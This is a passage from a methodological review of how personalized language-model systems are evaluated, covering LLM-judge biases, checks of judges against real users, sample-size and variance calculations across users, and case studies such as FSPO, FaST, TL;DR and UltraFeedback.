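| Model trained on other participants' choices | 72.8% | Not reported |

The criteria told GPT-5.2 not to favour an answer merely because it was longer or more personal, but this raised its accuracy by only 1.5 points. Even a rule that ignores the text does better. If one always picks the memory-based answer when GPT-5.2 or Claude wrote the pair and the other answer when Gemini did, the published counts imply 64.3% accuracy. (This rule has a small advantage, since it is based on the same data it is scored on.)

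The trained model is the only judge in the table that clearly beats that rule. It combines 12 features, such as length and whether the answer makes unwarranted assumptions about the user, and learns from people's choices how much weight to give each one. Its 72.8% accuracy was measured on participants who were not in the training data, and only for strong preferences. The model applies the same weights to everyone, so it can't learn that one person likes personal references more than another does.

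### How a biased judge can reverse a result

An inaccurate judge would do less damage if its mistakes favoured both systems equally. GPT-5.2's mistakes in the memory study did not. Its accuracy and the shares in the table imply that it picked the memory-based answer about 78% of the time when the user preferred that answer, and about 58% of the time when the user preferred the other one. If users prefer the personalized responses in a fraction w of comparisons, and these two rates stay the same, the judge will report a win rate of

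0.78w + 0.58(1 − w).

The judge's win rate for personalization would be 58% if every user preferred the generic response and 78% if every user preferred the personalized one. In the study, users chose memory-based answers 45% of the time, a narrow loss for personalization, but the judge's win rate was 67%, a clear win.

Researchers could in principle solve the formula for w and correct the result. But the reported win rate changes by only 20 points as w goes from 0% to 100%, so a one-point error in the reported rate becomes a five-point error in the estimate. The two rates could also change with a different system or group of users.

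The bias may come partly from judges rewarding what they would write themselves. Zhang and colleagues found that language models that mentioned user attributes more often, with phrases such as "Given your interest in machine learning", also tended to rate responses with such mentions higher. The correlation was 0.90, though across only five models. Human annotators rated responses with and without explicit mentions almost the same.

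The order of the responses is another source of error, as GPT-5.2's reversals on 22% of the memory study's pairs showed. Running each comparison in both orders exposes the problem, but researchers still have to decide what to do with contradictory verdicts. Discarding them can exaggerate a result. Suppose that a judge gives consistent verdicts on 50 of 100 pairs, with 35 wins and 15 losses, and contradicts itself on the rest. Discarding the contradictions gives a win rate of 70%, while counting them as ties gives 60%. (The numbers are invented.)

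Using the judge's stated confidence to settle contradictions isn't much better. GPT-5.2's average confidence, on a scale from 1 to 100, was 76.6 when it agreed with the user and 73.8 when it didn't. Even on pairs where it gave the same verdict in both orders, it agreed with the user only 60.2% of the time.

### When one model supplies the labels and the verdict

Evaluation becomes circular when the same kind of language model writes the responses, labels them for simulated users and judges the results, because the judge gives higher scores to methods that have learned its own tendencies.

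In *FSPO*, Singh, Hsu and colleagues (2026) allow a rare comparison of simulated results with real people's judgments. Their method trains a 3-billion-parameter Llama model to write for a user after seeing a few of that user's choices. For general questions, they created 1,500 personas. If a persona didn't determine which response its user would prefer, a model such as GPT-4o picked one at random and added a detail to the persona to justify the choice. Language models then read the personas to label the training pairs, and nearly the same procedure produced the win rates. The procedure discarded pairs if the verdict depended on the order of the responses.

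On simulated users, FSPO's responses beat those of the original Llama model 82.6% of the time. A version of FSPO that first writes a description of the user reached 90.3%, almost the same as the original model's 90.9% when given the true persona.

Fifty people recruited through Prolific first labeled some pairs of responses, which FSPO used as context. They then compared new responses to held-out questions, from a set of 11, without knowing which system had written them. FSPO won 68.2% of comparisons with the original model and 72.3% with a model fine-tuned on varied responses but not on preferences. The published significance test treats comparisons as independent, although each person made several. Even with each person counted as one observation, the standard error would be under 7 points, so the preference for FSPO is probably real.

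FSPO's win rate fell from 82.6% with simulated users to 68.2% with people. The two evaluations used different questions and users, so circularity may not explain the whole drop. The human results show that training on simulated users can produce responses that real people like, which the simulated win rate alone couldn't show.

FSPO's 68.2% win rate with real people doesn't show that they liked the responses because they were personalized. In simulation, a model trained on preferences in the same way, but apparently without any information about the user, beat the original model 72.4% of the time. General training on preferences could therefore account for all of FSPO's win rate with real people. A stronger human study would compare FSPO with that generic model, or show each person some responses that FSPO had written for someone else.

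*From Feelings to Metrics* (Itzhak, Stanovsky and colleagues, 2026) used LLM judges to compare coding assistants on behalf of four invented personas. For the beginner persona, GPT-5.1 beat the smaller GPT-OSS-20B in only 3% of comparisons on the original prompts, but in 77% after the prompts were rewritten to suit a beginner. Neutral rewrites raised its win rate only to 6%. But GPT-5.1 rewrote the prompts, wrote one of the two answers and was one of the three judges. The trends were mostly similar when another model rewrote the prompts, which makes it less likely that GPT-5.1's prompts favoured its own answers.

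Six graduate students checked 32 of these comparisons while imagining themselves as the personas. They agreed with the LLM judges 89% of the time on the original prompts, but the sample left out long responses and pairs on which the judges had no consensus. Only eight comparisons used personalized prompts. Agreement on those was low, and Itzhak and colleagues call the result inconclusive. The check therefore supports the judges on the easier comparisons but not on the personalized ones that produced the main finding.

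### Checking an LLM judge against real users

Statistical tests can help decide whether a language model can replace a human annotator. *ALTRA-TEST* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) repeatedly draws three human labels for each item, replaces one with the language model's label, and checks whether agreement falls by more than a small margin. In their experiments, about 100 items were often enough. They recommend the test only when agreement among the human annotators is at least 0.2 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

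This test suits tasks with one shared answer. In simulations with two groups of annotators, a model that followed the larger group usually passed, but a personalized benchmark needs to catch such a model. Omar and colleagues suggest running the test separately within each group, but that still requires several people to label every item, and only a given user can say what he or she prefers. A personalized benchmark can still borrow the idea of comparing the judge with the human it would replace, who in this case is the same user on another day.

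A check for a personalized benchmark could go as follows:

1. **Collect users' verdicts on new text.** Recruit people from the population that the claim is about. Show them responses to their own prompts from the systems under comparison, including a generic baseline, in random order. Allow ties, and don't remove long or difficult pairs. Repeat some comparisons in a later session.
2. **Fix the judge in advance.** Choose its prompt and the user information it sees with one group of users, and test it on another. If possible, use a model from a different family than those that wrote the responses or supplied training labels.
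3. **Run every comparison in both orders.** Count contradictory verdicts as ties and report how common they are.
4. **Measure agreement separately for each user, then average.** Compare the result with how often users repeat their own choices, and with simple rules such as always picking the longer response. Then run a swapped-user control by giving the judge another user's profile.
5. **Look for one-sided mistakes.** Compare how often the judge and the users prefer the personalized response, and calculate the judge's accuracy separately for each direction of the user's choice. A judge that picks personalized responses far more often than users do shouldn't decide whether personalization helps.
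6. **Compare the conclusions.** Calculate each system's win rate from the users' verdicts and from the judge's. What matters most is whether the judge would pick the same winner, with a similar margin. Set the largest acceptable difference before looking at the results, and calculate its uncertainty by resampling whole users instead of single comparisons.

Researchers can use a judge that passes the check to compare further versions of the same systems, then confirm the main result with a final sample of users. A judge that ranks systems correctly but inflates every score can still help them choose which versions to show to people. Researchers need to repeat the check when they use a new judge model, a different kind of prompt or a system with a very different style, because a judge's bias can change with the text being judged.

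## How many users and labels per user a comparison needs

In the worked example, the personalized reward model beat the generic baseline by six percentage points on 200 test labels from eight users. The advantage for another eight users would depend partly on luck in the choice of test pairs and partly on the between-user spread, which is how much the true advantage varies from user to user.

### The variance of an average advantage

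Suppose a benchmark has m users with n test labels each. Let δᵤ be user u's true advantage, meaning the difference in accuracy between the two methods if that person could supply unlimited test labels. Across the population, these advantages have a standard deviation of τ, the between-user spread. With only n labels, the observed advantage is

dᵤ = δᵤ + eᵤ,

where eᵤ is the error that comes from testing on those particular pairs.

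To find the size of that error, score each test label +1 if only the personalized model gets it right, −1 if only the generic one does, and 0 if both predict the same response. A user's observed advantage is the average of these scores. If the methods differ on a fraction q of the items, the scores have a variance of q − δᵤ², which is close to q because the advantage is small. Call this variance σ². Averaging n independent scores divides it by n, and averaging over m independently chosen users divides everything by m:

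variance of the average advantage = τ²/m + σ²/(mn).

*Power Contours* (Baker, Vilidaite and colleagues, 2020) uses the same formula for psychology experiments, with repeated trials in place of labels. As in Barreto and colleagues' bound, more labels per user reduce only the label noise. Unlimited labels would reveal each person's true advantage exactly, but there would still be only m people to average over.

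Both methods should predict the same labels, so that researchers can score the differences label by label. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, recommends this for any comparison of two models. Suppose two methods have accuracies of 64% and 70% and differ on 20% of labels. Treating the accuracies as if they came from separate tests gives a noise variance of 0.64 × 0.36 + 0.70 × 0.30 = 0.44 per label, while scoring the differences gives 0.20.

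### Worked intervals

In an invented example, one method's true advantage over another has a standard deviation of 8 points across users, the methods differ on 20% of test items, and each user provides 25 test labels. The variance between users is 8² = 64 squared percentage points. Label noise adds 0.20 × 100² = 2,000 for one label, or 2,000 / 25 = 80 for the average of 25. A single user's observed advantage therefore has a variance of 64 + 80 = 144 and a standard deviation of 12 points.

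With eight users and a standard deviation of 12 points between them, the standard error of the average is 12/√8 = 4.2 points. The 95% interval is ±10 points, which is 2.36 standard errors in each direction. The 2.36 comes from the t-distribution and is larger than the usual 1.96 because researchers have to estimate the standard deviation from only eight users.

| Users | Test labels per user | Total test labels | 95% interval |
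|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 25 | 200 | ±10.0 points |
| 8 | 125 | 1,000 | ±7.5 points |
| 8 | 1,000 | 8,000 | ±6.8 points |
| 40 | 25 | 1,000 | ±3.8 points |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | ±3.0 points |
| 400 | 25 | 10,000 | ±1.2 points |

Increasing the number of people from eight to 40, with 25 labels each, narrows the interval by more than 60%, whereas collecting 40 times as many labels from the same eight people narrows it by about a third.

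Medical researchers face the same limit when they assign whole clinics or schools to a treatment. *Sample size calculations for cluster randomised controlled trials* (Hemming, Girling and colleagues, 2011) shows that a trial with a fixed number of clinics can't reliably detect differences below a certain size, however many patients each clinic enrols. In the invented example, a benchmark with eight users needs an advantage of about 14 points to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Unlimited labels from each user would reduce that minimum only to about 9 points.

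Extra labels per user help more when the label noise is large compared with the spread. In one experiment that Baker and colleagues reanalysed, people repeatedly chose cards from good and bad decks. Going from 5 to 40 choices per person cut the number of people needed from 400 to 200, but increasing to 100 choices helped little more. By contrast, *Published estimates of group differences in multisensory integration are inflated* reports simulations in which going from 10 to 1,000 trials per person had no effect on statistical power, because people differed from one another so much more than their own responses varied. In the invented example, noise and spread contribute equally to the uncertainty at 2,000/64, or about 31 labels per user. Beyond that, most of the uncertainty comes from having too few users.

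If the total number of labels is fixed, spreading them over more users is always statistically better. *How Many Participants?*, an article on reaction-time studies, attributes this result to Rouder and Haaf, who add that the benefit is small when trial noise is much larger than the differences between people. The three rows with 1,000 labels show both patterns. Moving from 8 users to 40 halves the interval, but moving from 40 to 200 narrows it by less than a point.

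The formula also assumes that every user supplies the same number of labels. In the earlier example, one user has 900 test labels and nine have 10 each. User-averaged accuracy there has as much label noise as it would if each user had supplied about 11 labels, for a total of 111 instead of the actual 990.

### Claims about these users and claims about people

For a claim about a fixed team of eight, the formula omits the between-user spread because these eight people are the whole population. The standard error is √(2,000/200) = 3.2 points, and the interval is ±6.2 points. With 1,000 labels per person, the interval would be ±1.0 points.

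The six-point advantage in the worked example therefore has two intervals. For these eight users on further prompts, it runs from about 0 to 12 points, so even the claim about them is borderline. For people in general, it runs from −4 to 16. With 8,000 labels from eight people, researchers could correctly report a margin of error of one point for those eight, but the margin for people in general would be nearly seven.

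The test prompts are also a sample. If all users answer the same 25 prompts and some happen to suit the personalized model, adding users won't correct for it. Suppose the average advantage varies from prompt to prompt with a standard deviation of 10 points (again an invented figure). That variation alone gives a standard error of 10/√25 = 2 points, whatever the number of users. The interval for 400 users would then be more than ±4 points instead of ±1.2, unless the claim is only about those 25 prompts. Larger benchmarks can avoid this by rotating several blocks of test prompts among their users.

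### What a handful of users cannot show

A comparison with very few users gives weak evidence, even if every user favours the same method. Suppose a personalized model does better than the baseline for all five users in a benchmark. If the two methods were equally good, each user would be equally likely to favour either one, and all five would favour the same one with probability 2 × (1/2)⁵ = 0.0625. This is the p-value of a two-sided sign test, and it is above the conventional threshold of 0.05 no matter how large the advantages are or how many labels each user supplied. A t-test can give a smaller p-value, but it assumes that the advantages are normally distributed, and five users are too few to check that.

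With eight users, a sign test reaches significance only if all eight agree, since seven out of eight gives p = 0.07. Comparing several methods requires a stricter threshold. *evalci* (2026), a Python library for comparing language models, tests every pair of models and adjusts the results with Holm's procedure, which requires the smallest p-value to be below 0.05 divided by the number of comparisons. Five methods make ten pairs, so the threshold is 0.005. The smallest p-value possible with eight users is 0.0078, so no sign test between any two of the five methods could reach significance.

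A small pool may also leave out whole types of people. If 10% of the population has some unusual taste, a random pool of eight has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of including nobody with that taste, while a pool of 40 has a 1.5% chance. If a method harms none of the eight users, the 95% upper limit on the share of people it harms is still 31%. If it harms none of 40, the limit is 7%. Even a pool that includes a type of user may have too few of them to measure how well a method serves them. A pool of 40 would contain about four people from a 10% minority, and with the invented values above, the interval for their average advantage would be ±19 points.

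Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos (2026), in *Are we chasing ghosts?*, may have found signs of such gaps in data on toxic language. In two datasets with five or six annotators per comment, some comments divided people in a way that no grouping of those annotators could explain. In two other datasets, with about 70 or more annotators per item, some grouping could always explain the division. They suggest that the small panels lacked members of a relevant group. However, when they cut the large panels to as few as five people, the unexplained disagreement did not appear. Annotators in the large-panel datasets were also less divided to begin with, which may explain the difference better than panel size does.

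### Computing an interval by resampling users

The simplest reliable interval uses one number per user, that user's observed advantage. The interval's half-width is the standard deviation of these numbers divided by √m, multiplied by the t-value for m − 1 degrees of freedom. Spread and label noise don't need separate estimates, because both affect how much the observed advantages vary.

Resampling, also called the bootstrap, is a common alternative that works for more complicated scores as well:

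1. Draw m users at random from the m in the benchmark, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Keep all the test labels of each user drawn, with both methods' predictions.
3. Recalculate the average advantage.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

Resampling individual labels rather than users treats 200 labels from eight people as if they came from 200 people. If all users answer the same questionnaire, a claim about new prompts also requires resampling the prompts.

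With very few users, this procedure gives intervals that are too narrow. The eight users in the earlier example had invented advantages of 20, 20, 4, 4, 0, 0, 0 and 0 points. Resampling them gives an interval from about 1 to 12.5 points, which excludes zero, while the t-interval runs from −1.4 to 13.4 and includes it. None of the eight did worse with the personalized model, so no resampled average can be negative, although people outside the pool might well do worse.

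Flynn and Peters (2004), in *Use of the bootstrap in analysing cost data from cluster randomised trials*, warn that one common way of resampling whole clusters (here, users) is valid only when there are many of them. *Can the buck always be passed to the highest level of clustering?* applies two simple corrections. It multiplies the estimated variance by m/(m − 1), where m is the number of clusters, and uses the t-distribution. The ordinary bootstrap does neither, so with eight users its interval is more than a fifth too narrow.

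Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, tested several kinds of uncertainty intervals on simulated benchmarks with 3 to 100 questions. Bootstrap intervals and intervals based on the normal distribution both contained the true value too rarely. Even with 100 independent questions, 95% intervals based on the normal distribution contained it only 92.5% of the time. When questions came in related groups, only a Bayesian model that included the groups gave accurate intervals at every benchmark size.

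The test favoured the Bayesian methods because the simulated data came from the same distributions they assumed. Bowyer and colleagues also tried mismatched assumptions and found that the Bayesian intervals generally did no worse than the normal ones. Their normal intervals used multipliers such as 1.96, so the t-distribution would fix part of the failure. A Bayesian model of each user's advantage is a reasonable choice for a small benchmark, but with eight users the result will depend noticeably on what the researchers assume about the spread, so they should report it under more than one assumption.

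### How correlated labels shrink the sample

Another way to describe the problem is to ask how many independent labels a dataset is worth. If any two scores from the same user have a correlation of ρ, then k labels from that user carry as much information about the population average as

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

independent ones. The denominator is the design effect, which *Changing cluster composition in cluster randomised controlled trials* describes as the factor by which a clustered trial must increase its sample. With 22 pairs per user and a correlation of 0.05, it is 1 + 21 × 0.05 = 2.05, so the 22 pairs are worth about 11. However many labels a user supplies, they can never be worth more than 1/ρ, or 20 in this case.

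The between-user spread alone creates a correlation this small, which is easy to overlook. In the invented example, the correlation is 64/(64 + 2,000), or about 0.03, and the 200 labels provide as much information as about 115 independent ones. This correction is the earlier variance formula in another form, so applying both would correct for the same spread twice.

Labels from the same conversation or set of responses are correlated too, which matters even for a claim about one person. Miller measured the effect of similar groupings on ordinary benchmarks. In DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, accounting for shared passages tripled the standard error, so the questions provided only about as much information as 1,000 independent ones. In another reading test, RACE-H, the standard error rose by only 10%. The size of the correction therefore has to be estimated from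 data. Intervals based on one number per user automatically account for both kinds of correlation.

### Why research on raters gives different advice

Several studies ask how to divide a labelling budget between more items and more raters per item, and their recommendations seem to conflict.

Riley, Deutsch and colleagues (2024) report in *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* that rating each document once gave more stable rankings than rating half as many documents twice. Professional translators, seven for English–German and six for English–Chinese, marked errors in the output of 13 to 15 translation systems on 181 documents, with three translators per document. The researchers measured stability by sampling from these ratings to simulate many smaller studies, then checking how often one study's ranking contradicted a significant difference found in another.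 Stability also improved greatly when the same translator judged every system's output for a document, which supports testing all methods on the same users. But every simulated study drew on the same six or seven translators, so we can't tell from the results whether others would produce the same ranking.

In *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?*, Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) reach nearly the opposite conclusion. They fitted a simulator to real ratings of offensive and toxic text, then compared an ideal model, whose ratings follow the same distribution as people's, with a slightly distorted copy. Five to ten ratings per item were often too few to tell the two apart, and with a fixed budget it could help to collect as many as 100. The best split between items and raters depended on how the models were scored. More raters per item worked better when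 the score was the average error in each item's mean rating, while more items worked better when it was the number of items on which one model came closer to people's ratings.

*Forest vs Tree* (Pandita, Korn and colleagues, 2025) extended this work to categorical ratings. For every dataset, 1,000 labels or fewer were enough on at least one measure, almost always with more than ten raters per item.

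Both simulations treat ratings of different items as independent, as if nobody rated more than one. This assumption removes the part of the variance formula that depends on the number of people. Homan and colleagues acknowledge this limitation.

*Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (Pandita, Welty and colleagues, 2026) tests how the number of ratings needed changes when the same people rate many items. It resamples DICES, a dataset in which the same 123 people rated the safety of 350 chatbot conversations, either drawing new raters for each conversation or keeping one set of raters for all of them. With accuracy as the metric, 25,000 ratings were enough to detect a model with 20% of its ratings randomly altered when raters changed with each conversation, but 50,000 were not enough when the raters stayed the same. In a dataset of toxic comments,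 where each group of people had rated a batch of 20, keeping track of the groups raised the number of ratings needed from 500 to 2,500, again using accuracy but with 30% of ratings altered.

These simulations use artificially damaged models, so the exact numbers don't apply to real comparisons. The variance formula predicts the direction of the change, because ignoring who supplied each rating overstates how much information the ratings contain.

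Most of the apparent conflict disappears once we ask what an additional rater contributes in each case:

| Source | Question | What another rater on the same item adds |
|---|---|---|
| Riley and colleagues | Which translation system makes fewer errors? | A second reading of the same errors |
| Homan and colleagues; Pandita and colleagues, 2025 | Which model better matches the range of ratings an item receives? | A more precise estimate of that range |
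| Pandita and colleagues, 2026 | Would the result hold with different raters? | A larger sample of raters |
| Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos | Which groups account for disagreement? | More members of each group |
| A personalized benchmark | For how many people does a method work, and how well? | Another person whose choices the method must predict |

Tsirmpas and Pavlopoulos found that about 20 annotators per item were enough for their question, with little improvement beyond that. 100 items are often enough for the replacement test of Omar and colleagues, which never uses the annotators' identities. We can't infer from either number how many users a personalized benchmark needs, because both apply to other questions.

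In a personalized benchmark, asking a user about the same pair twice is equivalent to rating a document twice. Miller's analysis of repeated answers explains why a new pair is usually a better use of the budget. Repetition averages out inconsistency on one question but doesn't reduce the error that comes from which questions happened to be chosen. Researchers still need repeats on a subset of pairs to estimate the accuracy ceiling.

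### From a pilot to a sample size

Planning requires estimates of the label noise and the between-user spread, and both can come from a pilot. The label noise follows from how often the two methods differ. For the spread, Baker and colleagues rearrange the variance formula:

τ² = (variance of users' observed advantages) − σ²/n.

In one reaction-time experiment, the observed standard deviation between people was 42 milliseconds. The noise was 151 milliseconds per trial, but each person completed at least 200 trials per condition, so removing the noise's contribution lowered the standard deviation only to 41 milliseconds.

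With few users, subtracting label noise from the observed variance gives a very imprecise estimate of the spread between users. The eight advantages in the worked example (20, 20, 4, 4 and four zeros) have a variance of 78. If the methods differ on 20% of items, label noise alone would produce a variance of 80, so the estimated spread is zero. But assuming the advantages follow a bell curve, these data are compatible with any spread from zero to about 16 points, so a pilot with eight users can't establish that a method helps everyone equally.

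A better plan would go as follows, again with invented numbers:

1. State the population and the smallest advantage that would matter. Here the claim is about new users, and the smallest useful advantage is six points.

2. Run both methods on at least 20 pilot users from that population, keeping all of each user's labels together. Suppose that with 25 test labels each, the observed advantages have a standard deviation of 12 points and the methods differ on 20% of items. The estimated spread is √(144 − 80) = 8 points, but even with 20 users it could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 15.

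3. Calculate the number of users. For an 80% chance of detecting a true advantage of δ points at the 5% level, Miller's formula, with users in place of questions, gives

   m = 7.85 × (τ² + σ²/n) / δ².

This is 7.85 × 144/36 = 31.4. Adding two users to allow for the t-distribution and rounding up gives 34 users. If the spread is 15 points rather than 8, the comparison needs 69 users. Detecting a three-point advantage would take 128 users with a spread of 8, and about 270 with a spread of 15.

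4. Choose the number of test labels per user. If adding a user costs as much as c test labels, the most economical number is √(c × σ²/τ²). A held-out user who must first supply 20 context labels has c = 20 before any recruitment costs, so the best number is √(20 × 2,000/64) = 25. A larger spread would favour fewer labels from more people. If this number differs from the pilot's, repeat step 3 with the new value.

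5. Allow for dropouts and correlated labels. If 15% of users are likely to leave, 34 becomes 34/0.85 = 40. If several labels come from each conversation, use the noise measured between conversations, since the formula otherwise assumes that labels are independent.

6. Simulate the whole study before collecting it. Draw artificial users with the assumed spread, give each one noisy labels, and run the planned analysis 1,000 times to see how often it detects the advantage. Standard tools need care here. The power function in *evalci*, for instance, calculates how many items a comparison needs, and its correlation setting describes how two models perform on the same item, not how one user's labels are related.

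7. Fix the analysis, including the number of comparisons, before looking at the results. If the budget can't cover the number of users from step 3, narrow the claim now. Eight colleagues with several hundred labels each can settle which method suits those eight colleagues.

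## What published results from small pools can support

Readers of a study with only a few users often have to work out for themselves how far the result generalizes. Three of the four cases below have few users with many labels each. The fourth has 115 people but too few votes from each.

### FaST: eighteen simulated users

Thonet and colleagues designed their method, FaST, for a service that gives every new user the same short questionnaire. GPT-4o uses the questionnaire to propose 20 features on which the responses differ, such as humour or caution. A small language model scores every response on each feature from 1 to 5, and FaST learns one weight per feature from the user's choices. Each user gets a separate model, which could stay on that person's device. The design therefore has no held-out users. All 10 DnD characters and all 8 ELIP users supply training labels, and only the test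 questions are new.

FaST's reward model picked GPT-4o's choice on 69.4% of DnD test situations and 75.3% of ELIP test questions, averaged over users and then over five random splits of the questions. Guessing would score 33.3% and 25%. An earlier method that used the same 20 features came closest, with 66.5% and 72.8%, and a reward model fine-tuned on each user's labels scored 63.9% and 72.0%. Learning the weights for all eight ELIP users took about seven seconds on an ordinary processor, while fine-tuning took about 50 minutes on a high-end graphics chip.

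Luck can't explain a lead of 36 to 50 points over guessing, but it could explain much of the lead over the closest competitor. Suppose exactly one of the two methods is right on 20% of ELIP labels. The five test sets overlap, so together they carry about as much information as 500 labels. The 2.5-point lead would then have a standard error of about 2 points, even if the claim covers only these eight users. The choice of features can change test accuracy by a similar amount. When Thonet and colleagues used a feature list that GPT-4o had proposed from a different split, test accuracy fell by 2.7 points on DnD and 2.0 on ELIP, though validation accuracy hardly changed.

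The prediction results also lack a generic baseline, because every trained model learned from one user's labels. Perhaps most of the characters make the same sensible choice in most situations. A baseline that always predicts the majority choice would show how much of the 69.4% depends on knowing the character. Anyone can calculate it, since the data are public.

For generation, Thonet and colleagues trained a 3-billion-parameter Llama model for each user in several ways. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the language model on the user's chosen and rejected responses, with no reward model. Online-DPO does the same with new responses ranked by a reward model, and rejection-sampling fine-tuning (RFT) trains on the highest-scoring of several new responses. GPT-4o-mini scored each response from 0 to 5 and also compared responses in pairs.

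| Method | Score gain over the untrained model (DnD / ELIP) | Win rate over the untrained model (DnD / ELIP) | Elo rank out of 15 (DnD / ELIP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaST with Online-DPO | 0.48 / 0.42 | 82.1% / 73.4% | 2 / 3 |
| FaST with RFT | 0.46 / 0.57 | 80.5% / 73.8% | 3 / 5 |
| Fine-tuned reward model with RFT | 0.37 / 0.49 | 74.0% / 74.4% | 4 / 7 |
| DPO | 0.32 / 0.54 | 74.9% / 75.8% | 14 / 2 |
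| GPT-4o's original choice | 0.37 / 0.59 | 74.8% / 75.4% | 5 / 6 |

The best method differs between the two small pools. FaST is best on DnD, while on ELIP, DPO has the highest win rates over both the untrained model and GPT-4o's original choices. DPO's win rate against those choices is 52.8%, compared with 50.2% for the better version of FaST. In the Elo ranking for ELIP, only GPT-4o given the user's profile finished above DPO.

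DPO's rank differs even more, from second on ELIP to next to last on DnD. Its Elo rating on DnD was only 79 points above the untrained model's, which implies a win rate of about 61%, but DPO won 75% of its direct comparisons with that model. The same judge supplied both figures. The discrepancy might arise because the Elo comparisons used only five situations per user, or because the Elo rating also reflects DPO's results against every other method.

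None of these results comes with an interval or a breakdown by user. Thonet and colleagues averaged over users, then splits, then the validation and test questions. They discuss only one user individually, Grog, the half-orc barbarian. FaST raised Grog's score from 2.87 to 3.30, and the judge preferred FaST's actions to GPT-4o's original choices for Grog 70.7% of the time, compared with 58.9% across all the characters. They present this as evidence that FaST can help under-represented users. But Grog's original choices scored unusually low, which made them easier to beat, and one character out of ten can only suggest that under-represented users benefit. A table of results for all 18 users would let readers check whether they do.

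The evaluation is also partly circular, because GPT-4o supplied the labels and proposed the features, and a smaller model from the same family did the judging. ELIP's users differ in whether they want humour, expert language and detail, and GPT-4o's features for ELIP include humorous tone, technical jargon and precision, so a method that adds up weighted features is likely to do well on ELIP.

FaST's learned weights are readable, which is part of its appeal, but readers shouldn't trust them individually. Grog's weights favour direct action and count against self-preservation, as expected. But the largest is a positive weight on "evaluating or mitigating potential risks", which is odd for an impulsive barbarian. With 64 training choices and 20 overlapping features, individual weights can easily be wrong even when they predict well together.

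Thonet and colleagues make a reasonable case for datasets this small. A real service could ask a new user for a few dozen choices but not for thousands, and no earlier dataset combined a shared questionnaire with labels from each user and profiles that a person can read. They acknowledge that ELIP's simple profiles may miss the richness of real preferences. They will consider a future study in which participants answer ELIP's training and validation questions, then rate responses generated for them on the test questions. Such a study would replace the simulated users and the judge, the two weakest parts of the evidence.

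The study supports the claim that a few dozen consistent choices are enough to learn a described character's preferences, as GPT-4o interprets them, with few resources and with accuracy well above chance. It doesn't show that FaST would beat DPO for real people, or for styles of user beyond the eight it covered.

### TL;DR: the annotators who labeled the most

Real people annotated the Reddit summaries in TL;DR, and researchers usually keep only the most active annotators. Dong and colleagues kept five, while Cai and colleagues kept the 40 who had at least 50 labels, with about 3,750 labeled pairs each.

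Researchers can measure accuracy precisely for each annotator when each one provides thousands of labels. If half of someone's 3,750 labels are reserved for testing, that person's accuracy score has a standard error of about one point, compared with nine points for 25 test labels. Researchers can also simulate a shortage of labels without making the test less precise. Cai and colleagues kept the full test sets but trained on only 100 or 150 labels from each seen user and gave methods 50 labels from each held-out user.

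Prolific annotators are unusual, however. They had the time and patience to compare thousands of summaries of strangers' posts, and presumably met whatever standards the project set. If those standards rewarded agreement with the researchers, the remaining annotators will disagree with one another less than ordinary readers would, which leaves less room for personalization. Practice could have the opposite effect by making their choices more consistent, and so more predictable, than a new chatbot user's. Dong and colleagues' summary of the dataset has a question mark in the column for consistency. A partial check would be whether, among the 40, people with more labels agree with the others more often.

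Results from five people can describe those five. Cai and colleagues go further by holding out 20 of their 40 people to test new users. With 100 training labels per seen user, their Meta Reward Modeling scored 69.0% on held-out users, and the generic baseline trained from the same starting model scored 67.8%. Whether that 1.2-point lead would extend to other annotators depends on how much it varies between users, which they do not report. If we assume a between-user spread of 3 points, and that only one of the two methods is right on 20% of labels, the 95% interval from 20 people would be about ±1.5 points. But Cai and colleagues drew a new split 20 times, so nearly all 40 people were held out at some point. The interval from 40 people would be about ±1.0, which would make the lead just distinguishable from zero.

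Readers cannot answer this question from the published margins, which are standard deviations across the 20 splits. Even Skywork-Reward, an existing model that was not trained on these data, has a standard deviation of 0.8 points. Its predictions did not change between splits, so its score varied only because the test sets contained different people and labels. To answer the question, readers need the difference between two methods for each of the 40 people.

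A test on 20 held-out people can still settle some questions. If two methods were equally good, a given one would beat the other for at least 15 of the 20 people only about 2% of the time, so that result would be significant in a two-sided sign test. If a method harmed none of the 20, the 95% upper limit on the share of similar annotators it harms would be 14%. Both conclusions apply to people who label summaries in bulk and provide little evidence about how a method would serve people who ask a chatbot for advice.

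### UltraFeedback: telling two users apart

UF-P-2 and UF-P-4 are sets of two and four simulated users based on UltraFeedback, a public dataset in which GPT-4 rated responses separately for helpfulness, honesty, truthfulness and instruction following. Poddar and colleagues created one user for each quality, who always prefers the response rated higher on it. UF-P-2 has the users for helpfulness and honesty, and UF-P-4 has all four.

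Wang and colleagues used both sets in September 2026. These are their results with a language model of half a billion parameters, given four context pairs per prediction:

| Method | UF-P-2 | UF-P-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Generic reward model | 49.9% | 58.4% |
| Method of Poddar and colleagues | 50.2% | 57.7% |
| Context pairs in the prompt | 53.3% | 60.5% |
| Meta Reward Modeling | 69.6% | 59.4% |
| Method of Wang and colleagues | 75.4% | 64.0% |

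The generic model's 49.9% is what one would expect if the two users disagreed on every test pair. On such pairs, a method needs two abilities: it must recognize which user is asking, and it must apply that user's rule to new responses. If it recognizes the user with probability r and applies the rule correctly with probability a, its accuracy is

ra + (1 − r)(1 − a),

because two mistakes cancel out. An accuracy of 75.4% could mean perfect recognition and a rule that works 75.4% of the time, or the reverse, or about 86% for both. The benchmark can't distinguish these cases unless researchers also measure how often a method identifies the right user.

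A method may also need little understanding to recognize a user. Wang and colleagues drew all context pairs, for both training and testing, from one pool of 100. Training made three passes through 7,516 examples with four context pairs each, so each pair appeared about 900 times. A method could memorize which label on each pair belongs to which user without learning anything about helpfulness or honesty from the context. Testing with context pairs from a second pool would rule this out.

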